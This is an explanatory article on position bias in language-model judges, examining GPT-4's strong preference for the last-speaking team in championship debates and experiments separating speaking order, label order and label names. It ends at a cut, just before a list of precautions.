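# Position bias in language-model judges and the last speaker in a debate

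## What a language-model judge does and what "position" can mean

A language-model judge, or LLM judge, is a large language model prompted to evaluate text, for example to name the better of two answers or the winner of a debate. Position bias is a change in the judge's verdicts caused by where something appears in its input rather than by its quality. "Position" can mean several things. A debater may speak last, an answer may appear second on the page, or a side's name may come second in the question that asks for the winner. Each of these can shift the verdict. When *Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 judge debates between four teams, it chose one of the two later-speaking teams every time, and interpreting that result requires knowing which kind of position affected the verdicts.

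### The prompt, the material and the verdict

Setting up an LLM judge requires no training. The operator writes instructions, pastes in the material and reads the verdict in the model's reply. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes the usual prompt as containing the user's question, one or more candidate answers, the criteria, and sometimes a reference answer.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "LLM-as-a-judge" and includes the prompts used. The prompt for comparing two answers tells the model to act as an impartial judge and consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The model writes a short explanation, then ends with a code for assistant A, assistant B or a tie, which a program can extract and count.

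The same prompt includes an instruction to avoid position bias, which GPT-4 did not reliably follow. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It preferred whichever answer came first, and each time it called that answer more detailed and listed topics it covered. A judge's explanation is therefore weak evidence that the verdict rests on the content, since the model can produce a plausible explanation for either verdict.

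In pairwise judging, the model compares two answers to one question and picks the better one. In single-text judging, which many papers call pointwise, it scores one answer, from 1 to 10 in Zheng and colleagues' version. In listwise judging, it sorts a whole set of answers from best to worst. Pairwise judging can require many more judgments than scoring, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of contestants. Twenty models make 190 pairs per question but need only 20 scores. However, scores can miss small differences between two good answers, and Zheng and colleagues expect them to fluctuate more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

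Operators can convert between single-answer scores and pairwise choices. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the judge scores each answer separately and the higher score counts as a win. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes the reverse, turning many pairwise choices into a ranking by voting or a tournament. The choice of format matters for position bias because when a judge sees one answer at a time, no other answer comes before or after it in the prompt.

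### What people use the verdicts for

Much of the demand for language-model judges comes from people who need to rank models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call LLM judges the dominant way of evaluating language models and cite hundreds of documented deployments in companies' own systems. Public benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, also use them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points out that if a judge favours the first slot, a model whose answers happen to appear there may consistently get better evaluations.

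Developers also train models on the verdicts. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists learning from AI feedback among the applications of pairwise judging: a judge picks the better of two responses, and its picks become training data. Alternatively, a judge's score can serve directly as the reward, the number that training tries to raise. In either case an error in the judge becomes an error in what the new model learns. (A *reward model* is something slightly different. Developers train it on preference data to output a number, and it usually gives no explanation.)

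Judging debates is a more specialised use of a language model. Liang and colleagues wanted an automated judge because debate judging still relied on human annotation, and they thought one could be used in political, commercial and educational debates. Debates are harder to judge than pairs of answers because they are long and the judge has to follow how each speech deals with the ones before it.

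### One debate and four things that can vary

Suppose a town is considering closing its high street to cars. Ada is in favour and Ben is against. Before they debate, each writes a one-page statement without seeing the other's. Ada opens the debate by arguing that people would stay longer and spend more if they could walk without traffic. Ben replies that many customers come from villages without a bus and would drive to the retail park instead. Ada answers that the car park behind the church is half empty. Ben closes by pointing out that this car park shuts at six, while the restaurants earn their money in the evening. The judge receives the two statements, a transcript of the debate, and the question "Who won, Ada or Ben?"

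*Speaking order* is the order in which the debaters give their speeches. Here Ada speaks first and Ben last. Ben can answer everything Ada has said, but Ada has no turn left to suggest that the town keep the car park open until midnight.

*Presentation order* is the order in which the judge sees finished texts that do not depend on one another, here the two written statements. The operator can put Ben's statement above Ada's without changing either statement or the transcript below them.

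*Label order* is the order in which the final question names the sides. "Who won, Ben or Ada?" means the same as the original question, and the operator can switch to it without changing the statements or the speeches.

The *names of the labels* can also sway a verdict, even when all three orders stay fixed. The operator might call the debaters A and B, 1 and 2, or Pro and Con. Letters and numbers suggest a sequence, and Pro and Con have meanings of their own.

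Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two-sided debates from an online debating site. Their template had slots for the labels above each speech and in the closing question, so they could change the labels without changing the speeches. They also compared debates that Pro ended with debates that Con ended. Both models tended to favour the side named second in the question and the side that spoke last, and the choice of label names also affected their verdicts. The paper's terms can mislead, because "positional bias" there refers to label order and "order bias" to speaking order.

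In pairwise judging, the first answer is usually labeled "Assistant A", so a preference for that name is easy to mistake for a preference for the first slot. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by renaming the assistants. They used pairs of very similar answers, both from GPT-3.5, and showed each pair in both orders. With the usual names, Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, favored the first answer in both orders for 75.0% of pairs and the second in both orders for none. After the renaming, the figures were 11.2% and 28.7%. Much of Claude-v1's apparent preference for the first slot was therefore a preference for the name "Assistant A". GPT-4's preference for the first slot barely changed, from 30.0% to 28.7%, which suggests that the slot itself mattered in its case.

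### Primacy and recency

Primacy is the tendency to favour what comes early, and recency is the tendency to favour what comes late. On average, recent pairwise judges favour the first position. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, the judges chose the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders in 4.2%. But the direction depends on the model. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), GPT-4 tended to favour the first position while ChatGPT preferred the second.

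"Primacy" and "recency" are incomplete terms unless we say which order they refer to. GPT-4 showed primacy when Zheng and colleagues gave it two independent answers, and recency when Liu and colleagues gave it debates. So we can't predict how a judge will decide Ada and Ben's debate just from knowing that it favours the first of two answers.

### Why answers can change places and speeches cannot

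The operator can swap Ada's and Ben's written statements because neither responds to the other. Swapping them doesn't change their quality, so if the judge consistently favors the same position, the judge is biased. The swap test, in which the operator has each pair judged in both orders, works only if the order doesn't affect the answers' quality.

Sometimes only part of the material can be reordered. *Amulet* (2025) uses judges to compare two candidate replies to a conversation. The conversation has to stay in its original order, but the researchers freely swap the two replies at the end. Where each assistant has had a whole conversation with the user, Zheng and colleagues show one complete conversation after the other, so the two can be swapped without changing anything within either.

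When speeches reply to one another, their order can't be changed separately from their content. If the operator moves Ben's closing speech to the top of the transcript, Ben attacks a proposal about a car park that nobody has made yet. The alternative is to hold the debate again with Ben opening, but that changes the speeches. Ben can no longer respond to Ada's opening before making a case, and Ada gets the last word and the chance to bring up midnight opening. The judge then has different arguments to assess, so a different verdict may well be correct.

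A preference for the last speaker is much harder to interpret than a preference for the first of two answers. The judge may be favoring the position itself, or the last speaker may have debated better because speaking last let them answer more. A reference verdict, such as the decision of human judges on the same debate, helps to distinguish these explanations. *Last-speaker preference* means that an LLM judge picks the side that spoke last more often than that side wins under the reference verdict. This preference does not prove an error in any single debate, since human judges may have order effects of their own.

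### The British Parliamentary format

The debates in which GPT-4 favoured the later teams followed the British Parliamentary format, the one in use at the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC). It has four teams of two speakers each. Opening Government (OG) and Closing Government (CG) argue for the motion, and Opening Opposition (OO) and Closing Opposition (CO) argue against it. WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) gives every speaker one speech of seven minutes, in this order:

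| Speech | Team | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OG | Prime Minister |
| 2 | OO | Opposition Leader |
| 3 | OG | Deputy Prime Minister |
| 4 | OO | Deputy Opposition Leader |
| 5 | CG | Government Member |
| 6 | CO | Opposition Member |
| 7 | CG | Government Whip |
| 8 | CO | Opposition Whip |

Every team competes with the other three, including the one on its own side. The human judges discuss the debate and rank the teams from first to fourth, without ties. OG defines the motion and makes the first case for it, and OO rebuts that case and builds its own. Each closing team must add something new that is consistent with what its opening team argued. The last speaker of each closing team, the whip, sums up for the whole side.

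The teams have very unequal chances to respond. OG finishes its second speech with five speeches still to come, while CO's second speech ends the debate. The opening teams can then respond only through points of information, which are interjections of up to 15 seconds during the middle five minutes of an opponent's speech. But the speaker can refuse them, and only the opposing side may offer them, so OG cannot use them against CG.

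The rules contain a partial safeguard against the advantage of the last word. The Opposition Whip must not introduce new arguments, on the ground that nobody will be able to respond, and judges should ignore any that slip in. The Government Whip, who still has one speech to come afterwards, may officially introduce new material, though the manual discourages it. But the ban does not extend to rebuttal, to new examples or to new defences of old arguments. CO's final speaker can therefore still attack what every government speaker has argued, and no government speech follows. (These rules can change between editions: WUDC has amended the manual several times, most recently for the 2026 championship in Sofia.)

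### Which GPT-4

"GPT-4" in these studies means particular versions of the model from 2023 and 2024. Zheng and colleagues' printed examples come from gpt-4-0314, Liu and colleagues used gpt-4-1106-preview, and Liang and colleagues used gpt-4-0125-preview. OpenAI had withdrawn all three by the end of October 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. It recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as replacements but has since scheduled those for shutdown too, on 11 December 2026 and 14 January 2027. Operators can no longer use the judges from these studies or rerun the tests on them through OpenAI's standard service, so they have to measure order effects in whatever model now does the judging.

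## GPT-4's verdicts in four-team debates

Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 22 championship debates in the British Parliamentary format, three times each, and it never chose an opening team as the winner. Of the 66 verdicts, 56 went to Closing Opposition, the team that speaks last, and ten went to Closing Government. The human panels at the same debates had chosen opening teams more often than closing teams, and Closing Opposition least often.

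### The debates and their winners

The debates come from the knockout rounds of WUDC (2020 to 2023), the European Universities Debating Championship (2019 to 2022) and the North American Debating Championship (2021 and 2023). None of these competitions publishes official transcripts, so Liang and colleagues transcribed the video recordings with the speech-recognition model Whisper and checked the output by hand. They kept only the debates they could transcribe in full. The transcripts average about 15,100 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

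The reference verdicts are the decisions of the human panels. Under WUDC's rules, a panel has about 15 minutes to discuss the debate and votes only if the judges can't reach consensus. Panels rank all four teams, but Liang and colleagues could collect only the names of the winners. Two teams advance from each quarter-final or semi-final, so 16 of the debates have two winners and six have one. The two winners can be on opposite sides. GPT-4's verdict counted as correct if it named any winning team.

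| Team | Debates won | Verdicts expected from the real winners | GPT-4's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening Government (OG) | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Opening Opposition (OO) | 16 | 30 | 0 |
| Closing Government (CG) | 8 | 13.5 | 10 |
| Closing Opposition (CO) | 6 | 10.5 | 56 |

The third column shows the average results a judge would produce by picking one of the real winners at random each time. A sole winner adds 3 to its team's figure, and each of two joint winners adds 1.5.

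GPT-4 (gpt-4-0125-preview) received all eight speeches of each debate in a single input. It wrote an assessment, and a second call to the model turned the assessment into the name of a winner. Liang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choice, to 0. They also tried ChatGPT the same way, but most of the debates exceeded its limit of 16,385 tokens. It completed 9 of 66 attempts and got all nine wrong. GPT-4 was the only model in the paper that received every debate in a single input.

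### GPT-4's accuracy compared with fixed guesses

GPT-4 named a winning team in 23 of its 66 verdicts (34.85%). Liang and colleagues give no baseline, so the ones below are calculated here from their counts of winners. A random pick would be right a quarter of the time in the 6 debates with one winner and half the time in the 16 with two, which averages to 43% over all 22 debates. A judge that always named CO would be right in 6 debates (27%), and one that always named OO would be right in 16 (73%).

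GPT-4 scored below the random pick, but 22 debates are too few to conclude that it was worse than chance. A judge guessing at random could easily score anywhere from about 23% to 63% on a set this small.

The comparison with a rule of always choosing CO is more useful. That rule would give 18 correct verdicts out of 66, and GPT-4 had 23. The five extra must come from the ten times it chose CG, so at least half of those verdicts were correct. GPT-4 may therefore have responded a little to what the teams said, but it judged each debate three times, so the whole gain could come from two debates.

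GPT-4 never picked an opening team, which also limited its score. The closing teams had 14 wins in total, so at least eight of the 22 debates had no closing winner. GPT-4 was wrong about those debates in all three runs, which accounts for at least 24 of its 43 errors.

The 73% for OO is higher than the score of any judge in the paper, including Liang and colleagues' own method. Nobody could have used that rule in advance, since it depends on knowing that OO happened to do well in these debates. But it shows that accuracy alone can be misleading. If GPT-4 had favoured OO as heavily as it favoured CO, it would have looked like an excellent judge. Anyone who tests a debate judge should therefore compare how often it names each position with how often that position really won, before looking at its accuracy.

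### The water-management debate

Liang and colleagues print GPT-4's full assessment of one debate, on the motion "This House Would transfer management of all water resources to an international body". The human panel advanced both government teams, OG and CG, but GPT-4 chose CO.

The assessment starts out even-handed. It summarizes each team in a paragraph, then describes three points of disagreement between the two sides. OG argued that water is a human right and that rivers and shortages cross borders. OO replied that powerful countries would dominate such a body and that existing regional cooperation works better. CG said that good design could solve the practical problems, and that Western countries would act in good faith because they had no direct stake in other countries' water. CO warned of war and preferred voluntary regional agreements.

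In its evaluation, GPT-4 notes that all four teams stayed on topic, but it assesses only the two closing teams, CG and CO, on logic, framework, supporting analysis and rebuttal. It gives no reason why OG, one of the two real winners, should lose to either of them.

According to GPT-4, CG's rebuttal dealt well with OO's practical objections but did not fully answer CO's points about Western influence. CG's second speech came after CO's first, so CG could have answered any points made there, but it could not answer CO's second speech, which ended the debate. GPT-4's assessment doesn't distinguish between the two speeches, so CG may have lost credit for not answering points that CO raised only after CG had finished speaking.

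Under WUDC's manual, judges should estimate how well a team's material would have stood up to a reply when an earlier team had no chance to rebut it. In the manual's example, with OG and CO, judges should first ask whether anything in OG's case already answers CO, then whether CO dealt with it, and then whether CO accepted points of information from OG. The format description in GPT-4's prompt covers the teams' roles and points of information but not this procedure.

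Speaking order can evidently sway human judges too. One of the manual's examples of poor feedback comes from a panel that ranked the closing teams higher because their arguments "really stuck with us at the end of the debate". The manual presents this as a case of deciding quickly and justifying the decision afterwards.

The water debate is a single example that Liang and colleagues selected, and a judge's written reasons are weak evidence of what produced its verdict. But the assessment already declares CO the most persuasive team, so the preference for CO probably did not first arise when the second call extracted a name.

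### The authors' conjecture

Liang and colleagues suggest that position bias "could be a significant factor" in GPT-4's poor results. They conjecture that when the arguments from all the debaters are "similarly strong", a language model may favour whoever speaks last, because that speaker "can refute other debaters while not being refuted by others" and so seems more convincing. The summary on their project page omits the condition that the arguments be similarly strong, so its claim applies to debates in general.

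The condition is plausible for these debates, since only strong teams reach the quarter-finals of a world championship, but nobody measured it. The collection records who won but not by how much, so it doesn't show which debates were close. If speaking last only affects the verdict when teams are similar, then nearly all of these debates must have been close for CO to receive 56 of the 66 verdicts. Otherwise GPT-4's preference was stronger than the conjecture implies.

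The conjecture also combines two explanations that would call for different remedies. A judge may favour CO because its speech comes at the end of the text, whatever the speech contains, which is position bias in the strict sense. Or it may favour CO because the last speech contains rebuttals that no one answered. In that case the judge is responding to the content, but mistakenly treats an unanswered point as unanswerable.

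In GPT-4's verdicts, CO did best and CG second best. Unanswered rebuttals could explain this order, because the other side still has three speeches to give after OG's last speech, two after OO's, one after CG's and none after CO's. A judge that simply favoured whatever it read most recently would produce the same order.

A preference for the opposition side can't explain the result by itself. OO argued against the motion, as CO did, and won 16 of the debates, but GPT-4 never chose it.

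### How much weight the result can bear

The 66 verdicts are much less evidence than 66 separate debates would be. At temperature 0 a model tends to give the same answer each time, so the second and third runs add little. (They were not exact copies. Ten verdicts for CG don't divide evenly by three, so GPT-4 must have changed its mind about at least one debate.)

The preference for CO remains after this correction. If each debate counts once and goes to the team GPT-4 named in at least two of the three runs, ten verdicts can give CG a majority in at most five debates, which leaves at least 17 of the 22 for CO. A judge that picked among the four teams at random would give CO 17 or more debates less than once in two million tries.

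The human verdicts are a less reliable standard than they appear in the table. OO got 16 of the 38 wins, whereas an even split would give each of the four positions 9.5. That might be luck, or the motions may have suited OO, or speaking order may have influenced the panels too. Still, if GPT-4 was right about every debate, then in at least eight of them the panels put through the wrong teams, from the wrong half of the debate.

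The experiment cannot identify the cause, because CO came last in several ways at once. The system message, which gives the general instructions at the start of the prompt template, describes the teams' roles in the order OG, OO, CG, CO. It also has a slot for a list of the debaters' names. The paper shows the slot unfilled but uses the same order everywhere else, so CO was probably last in that list too. The speeches follow in speaking order, so the last 1,900 tokens or so that GPT-4 read before writing its assessment were CO's closing speech. The team names may also matter, since "Closing Opposition" suggests an ending.

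Liang and colleagues varied none of this. Reordering the speeches would have made the replies nonsensical, but they could have described CO's role first, reversed the list of names or given the teams neutral names. If the verdicts had changed with the order of the list, the speeches would have had little effect on them.

Liang and colleagues also ran the same judges on 25 machine-translated debates from a Catalan tournament, where the side that speaks first also speaks last. GPT-4 did unusually well on these debates and beat their own method. They think the switch in the final turn may have reduced the bias. But these debates had two sides instead of four and all shared one motion, and the paper doesn't report how often GPT-4 chose each side, so the improvement could have other causes.

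All the four-team results also come from one version of one model. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and a different version of GPT-4 leaned towards the concluding side in two-sided debates, so the tendency was probably not limited to this version. It is less clear whether it persisted in later models judging four teams. In *DebateBench*, Tiwari, Seth and colleagues (2025) gave 32 British Parliamentary debates and WUDC's judging manual to GPT-4o, o1 and Claude Haiku 3.5, and asked them to rank all four teams. All three models were off by about one rank on average. If that is an average per team, it is only a little better than random ranking, which would be off by 1.25. But the paper doesn't break the errors down by team, so the models may have favoured CO, favoured another position or simply ranked badly.

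Tiwari and colleagues' collection includes the human judges' full rankings and their scores for every speech, which the earlier collection lacks. A researcher could use them to identify the close debates and check whether a preference for the last team appears only in those, as the conjecture implies.

OpenAI has withdrawn this version of GPT-4, but Liang and colleagues have released the transcripts, motions, winners and judge settings, so an operator can still give the 22 debates to a current model. The operator can count the model's verdicts for each team, then run the debates again with CO described and listed first. The speeches are the same in both runs, so any consistent shift in the verdicts must come from the prompt.

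## Separating speaking order from the order and names of the labels

GPT-4 chose Closing Opposition in 56 of 66 verdicts. The team both spoke last and appeared last in the prompt, so we can't tell from these verdicts which was responsible. Liu and colleagues separately measured the effects of speaking order, label order and label names in two-sided debates.

### The debates and the procedure

The debates come from debate.org, a website where one user argued for a motion (Pro), another argued against it (Con), and others voted on who did better. The site has closed, but *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) reports 78,376 debates and 195,724 votes in the data that researchers saved from it.

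Liu and colleagues kept only debates that ran three to five rounds without a forfeit and in which one side led by more than two votes on who made the more convincing arguments. These debates average about 1,600 words, and the winner's average lead was about five votes. The two-vote minimum excludes the closest debates, where order might matter most.

On debate.org, Con usually spoke last and usually won. A judge biased only toward Con would therefore also appear biased toward last speakers. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues drew a balanced sample of 1,300 debates, with 325 in each of four groups: Pro spoke last and won, Pro spoke last and lost, Con spoke last and won, and Con spoke last and lost. By the audience's votes, each side won half of these debates, and the last speaker also won half.

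The closing question tells the judge to answer with one side's label and nothing else. Liu and colleagues made three comparisons:

1. For speaking order, they compared the verdicts on debates that Pro ended with the verdicts on debates that Con ended.
2. For label order, they asked for the verdict with Pro always named first, then again with the order shuffled from debate to debate.
3. For label names, they used four pairs: A/B, P/C, 1/-1 and Pro/Con, with the Pro side's name given first here. They also exchanged the names within each pair, so that the Pro side became B and the Con side became A.

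The first comparison is between different debates. In the other two, the judge reads the same speeches again under different labels, so any consistent shift must come from the labels.

### The effect of speaking last

With the labels A and B, GPT-4 named Pro in 359 of 650 debates that Pro ended (55%) and in 293 of 649 that Con ended (45%). The gap was wider for GPT-3.5, which named Pro in 389 of 642 debates that Pro ended (61%) and in 215 of 642 that Con ended (33%).

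A chi-square test compares these counts with those expected if the verdict were unrelated to who spoke last, and gives the probability that chance alone would produce so large a gap. That probability was below 0.001 for both models. Phi measures the strength of the association, from 0 (none) to 1 (the last speaker always wins, or always loses). Phi was 0.099 for GPT-4 and, calculated from the counts, about 0.27 for GPT-3.5.

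The audience chose the last speaker in exactly half of these debates, so a judge's preference for the last speaker is the amount by which its own share exceeds 50%. GPT-4 chose the last speaker in 55% of debates, a preference of 5 points, and GPT-3.5 in 64%, a preference of 14 points. The table gives the same calculation for all four pairs of names.

| Judge | Names (Pro side/Con side) | Named Pro when Pro ended | Named Pro when Con ended | Named the last speaker |
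|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | A/B | 61% | 33% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | P/C | 62% | 29% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1/-1 | 37% | 11% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | Pro/Con | 65% | 37% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | A/B | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | P/C | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 1/-1 | 44% | 37% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | Pro/Con | 31% | 25% | 53% |

(The paper prints "1/-1" for the last row too, but that is evidently a slip for Pro/Con. Two of the GPT-3.5 counts also add up to slightly more than the 650 debates available, so small differences in the table mean little.)

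Changing the names of the labels hardly affected the preference for the last speaker, so that preference can't be a by-product of one choice of labels. The names did have a large effect on how often each side won. GPT-4 chose the Pro side as the winner in half of the debates when the labels were A and B, but in only 28% when they were Pro and Con.

It was also far weaker than the preference for Closing Opposition in the four-team debates. Those debates were much longer and probably more evenly matched, and they had four teams instead of two. Any of these differences, or the version of GPT-4, could have contributed to the gap.

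### The effects of label order and label names

When Liu and colleagues shuffled the label order, Con no longer came second in every question, and it won fewer verdicts. With the A/B labels, GPT-4 switched from Con to Pro in 54 debates and from Pro to Con in only 6. McNemar's test uses only the debates whose verdict changed and checks whether the changes went mainly one way. They did for both models and all four pairs of names, always favouring the side named second.

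Shuffling the labels in the question leaves their order unchanged in about half the debates, so reversing the order in every debate should have roughly twice the effect. On that assumption, being named second instead of first gave a side an advantage of about 7 percentage points with GPT-4 and the A/B labels. The gap due to speaking last was 10 points. For GPT-3.5, the effect of label order was about 9 points with A/B and 29 with P/C. An operator who always names the last speaker second will measure both effects together and may attribute the total to speaking last.

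The names had an even larger effect in some cases. When the two sides swap names, a judge that picks the same side both times has to change its answer from A to B, or from B to A. The next table counts the debates in which the judge gave the same label both times and so picked a different winner.

| Names exchanged | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | "B" 36 times, "A" 4 times | "B" 178 times, "A" 59 times |
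| P and C | "C" 134 times, "P" 6 times | "P" 166 times, "C" 99 times |
| 1 and -1 | "-1" 166 times, "1" 11 times | "-1" 556 times, "1" 33 times |
| Pro and Con | "Con" 581 times, "Pro" 6 times | "Con" 298 times, "Pro" 147 times |

Exchanging "Pro" and "Con" changed GPT-4's verdict in 587 debates, about 45% of the sample. Confusion may explain some of these changes. The speeches make it obvious who supports the motion, so a judge might decide that the opponent won and answer "Con" in its usual sense, although the prompt now gives that name to the supporter. But confusion alone should also have led GPT-4 to answer "Pro" both times in many debates, and it did so in only six. GPT-4 evidently leaned towards the word "Con" as well.

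The choice of label names also affects how often the judge agrees with the audience, and the worst pair was different for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On a separate sample of 1,500 debates in their natural proportions, GPT-4 agreed with the audience 80% of the time with Pro/Con and 84% to 86% with the other pairs. GPT-3.5's agreement fell from about 82% to 72% when the names were 1 and -1.

GPT-3.5 showed little preference between the labels M and N, which are neighbours in the alphabet but don't usually stand for first and second. Such a pair may not be neutral for every model. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) labelled multiple-choice options with rare symbols that have no natural order. The models still favoured some symbols, and shuffling the symbols changed the bias unpredictably.

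*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) tried to separate a preference for an option's name from a preference for its place by shuffling the names in one test and removing them in another. Removing the names notably reduced the bias, which suggested that they were a main cause. But *When Benchmarks are Targets* found the shuffling test inconclusive because its results varied widely between models. Names are hard to remove from a debate because the judge uses them to tell which speeches belong to the same side, so the practical course is to give each side each name in turn.

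### The leaning that remained

Liu and colleagues also shuffled names and label order together. They report that GPT-3.5 still leaned towards the Pro side and GPT-4 towards the Con side. They suggest that GPT-3.5 may tend to agree with the motion.

The leaning was probably small, and its direction is uncertain for GPT-4. The counts in the paper's tables can be combined to estimate how often each model would pick Pro with everything shuffled. The estimates for GPT-3.5 are about 56% with the labels A/B and 51% with 1/-1, and those for GPT-4 are about 55% and 49%. GPT-4's A/B figure therefore suggests a leaning towards Pro, which contradicts the paper's description.

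These estimates also show that a judge's biases can offset one another, so that its total doesn't reveal them. When Pro was labelled A and named first, and Con was labelled B, GPT-4 chose Pro in 652 of 1,299 debates, almost exactly half. GPT-4 favoured the name B and the side named second, which both helped Con, but something else helped Pro by about as much.

Newer judges can also favour one side. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), a jury of six AI judges, drawn from three models, decided 60 policy debates, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of them. The debaters wrote their speeches for each round simultaneously, so neither side could answer the other's final speech. Prasad and Nguyen call the result unexplained. The six motions may have favoured the opposition despite efforts to balance them, or the order of the speeches on the page may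 have influenced the judges.

### Asking for an analysis first

A common suggestion is to have the judge write an analysis before naming a winner. Liu and colleagues tried this in a pilot with GPT-3.5 and the A/B labels. In the new prompt, they told the model to evaluate the debate in full, not to let order affect its judgment, and to give its verdict on the last line.

Con was labelled B and came second in the question, so the original prompt favoured Con. With the analysis, GPT-3.5 named Pro more often than with the original prompt, and more often even than with the label order shuffled, when coming second no longer helped either side overall. If the analysis had only removed the preference for the second label, the two results should have matched. Liu and colleagues concluded that the analysis had more likely added a bias towards Pro, which counteracted the existing bias.

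Another possible explanation is that the analysis weakened both label preferences. Con was still B in the shuffled condition, and GPT-3.5 preferred the name B, so weakening both preferences would also have raised Pro's share above the shuffled result, without adding any new bias. A fairer comparison would have shuffled the names as well. Liu and colleagues say the question needs more experiments.

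The distinction matters in practice because one bias cancels another only under particular conditions. If the operator later names Con first, or gives Pro the letter B, both biases may favor the same side.

### The check on 52 longer debates

Liu and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with GPT-4 on debates from Intelligence Squared (IQ2), a series of live public debates. According to *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016), the collection contains all 108 debates IQ2 held in the United States from September 2006 to September 2015. The audience votes before and after each debate, and the side that gains more support wins. In 30% of the debates, the two sides' gains differ by less than ten points.

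The full transcripts average about 17,600 words, eleven times the length of the debate.org debates. Con both spoke last and won in only 13 debates, so a sample balanced across the four combinations of last speaker and winner could hold at most 13 of each, or 52 in all.

The evidence on speaking order is weak. GPT-4 picked Pro as the winner in 11 of the 26 debates when Pro spoke last and in 7 of the 26 when Con did. The difference again favors the last speaker, but chance could easily produce a difference of four debates.

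The labels, by contrast, had very large effects. The audience had judged Con the winner of 26 of the 52 debates. The table shows how many GPT-4 gave to Con with the A/B labels.

| | Question names Con second | Question names Con first |
|---|---|---|
| Con is B | 49 | 18 |
| Con is A | 18 | 2 |

The speeches were the same in all four cells, but Con won nearly every debate or almost none depending on the labels. Each of the two label effects shifted about 45% of the verdicts on average. On the shorter debates, the same labels had shifted GPT-4's verdicts by only a few points. Liu and colleagues didn't test why the effects were larger on the IQ2 debates. It may be because these debates are longer, or because many of them are close.

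The average over the four cells is 42% for Con, which is much closer than either extreme to the audience's half. So for long transcripts like those of the university championships, a verdict from a single arrangement of the labels may show little about the debate.

### How far to trust the audience

The measure of last-speaker preference depends on the reference verdict, which on debate.org is the audience's vote. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020) used the same vote but excluded debates that were tied or decided by one vote.

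This audience also usually sided with the last speaker. Liu and colleagues report that always picking the last speaker matches the audience's vote 67.5% of the time, compared with 65.7% for LLaMA2-70B, an open model they also tested.

The rule succeeds partly because Con spoke last in about 78% of the debates and usually won. Con won between 55% and 63% of all the debates, depending on the number of rounds, and 65% in *Sequence Graph Network for Online Debate Analysis* (2024), which selected its debates differently. But Con's advantage can't be the whole explanation. If Liu and colleagues' figures all describe the same debates, Pro must have won at least about 60% of the debates in which it spoke last, although it won only about 40% overall.

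The voters may have been biased towards the last word, or the last speakers may really have argued better, since they could answer everything their opponents had said. The last speakers may also have picked motions that looked easy to defeat. In the paper's sample debate, the opening speaker thanks whoever accepts the challenge, which suggests that users could choose which debates to join.

Balancing the sample doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose that the last speaker argued better in 65% of all debates and that the audience recognised the better side 85% of the time. The audience would then wrongly give some debates to the first speaker, so even after balancing, the last speaker would have argued better in about 58% of the sample, and a perfect judge would name the last speaker that often. GPT-4 named the last speaker 55% of the time, so its small preference could come entirely from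 errors in the votes. That explanation fits GPT-3.5 less well, because it named the last speaker 64% of the time. The difference between the two models can't come from the debates, since both judged the same sample.

Agreement with audience votes can also make a biased judge look more accurate than it is. Two of the researchers judged 75 debates themselves and agreed with the audience on 77% and 79% of them, while GPT-4 agreed on 84%, a difference of only four or five debates. Where last speakers usually win the vote, a judge biased towards them will agree with the audience more often for that reason alone.

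### A design that crosses all three

An operator can measure the three effects together by combining every speaking order with every label order and every assignment of names. For Ada and Ben's debate about closing the high street, this gives eight versions. The labels are named M and N because those letters have no meaning in a debate.

| Who closes the debate | Named first in the question | Ada's name | Ben's name | How to produce it |
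|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Ada | M | N | Use the original debate |
| Ben | Ada | N | M | Edit the labels |
| Ben | Ben | M | N | Edit the question |
| Ben | Ben | N | M | Edit both |
| Ada | Ada | M | N | Hold a new debate |
| Ada | Ada | N | M | Edit the new debate's labels |
| Ada | Ben | M | N | Edit the new debate's question |
| Ada | Ben | N | M | Edit both |

Each motion therefore needs two debates, and the operator can make the other six versions by editing those two. If the speakers address each other by name, the operator has to change those names too.

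Reversing the speaking order requires a new debate, because speeches that answer one another can't simply be swapped. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore ran each turn-by-turn debate again with the other side speaking first.

When debaters write their speeches simultaneously, researchers can test the effect of the order on the page without running a new debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debaters saw only the earlier rounds when they wrote, so the researchers could swap the two speeches within each round. Swapping them can't test the advantage of answering last, because neither speech was a reply to the other.

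Each effect is the difference between two averages, each taken over four versions. To find the effect of speaking last, the operator takes the share of verdicts for Ada when Ada closes and subtracts her share when Ben closes. Both averages contain every arrangement of the labels equally often, so the label effects cancel. The operator calculates the effects of being listed second and of being called N the same way. Speaking last may also matter more under some labels than others, which is worth checking. Liu and colleagues' published counts don show whether it depends on label order, because they always named Pro first when they measured the effect of speaking last.

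A few precautions make the results easier to interpret:

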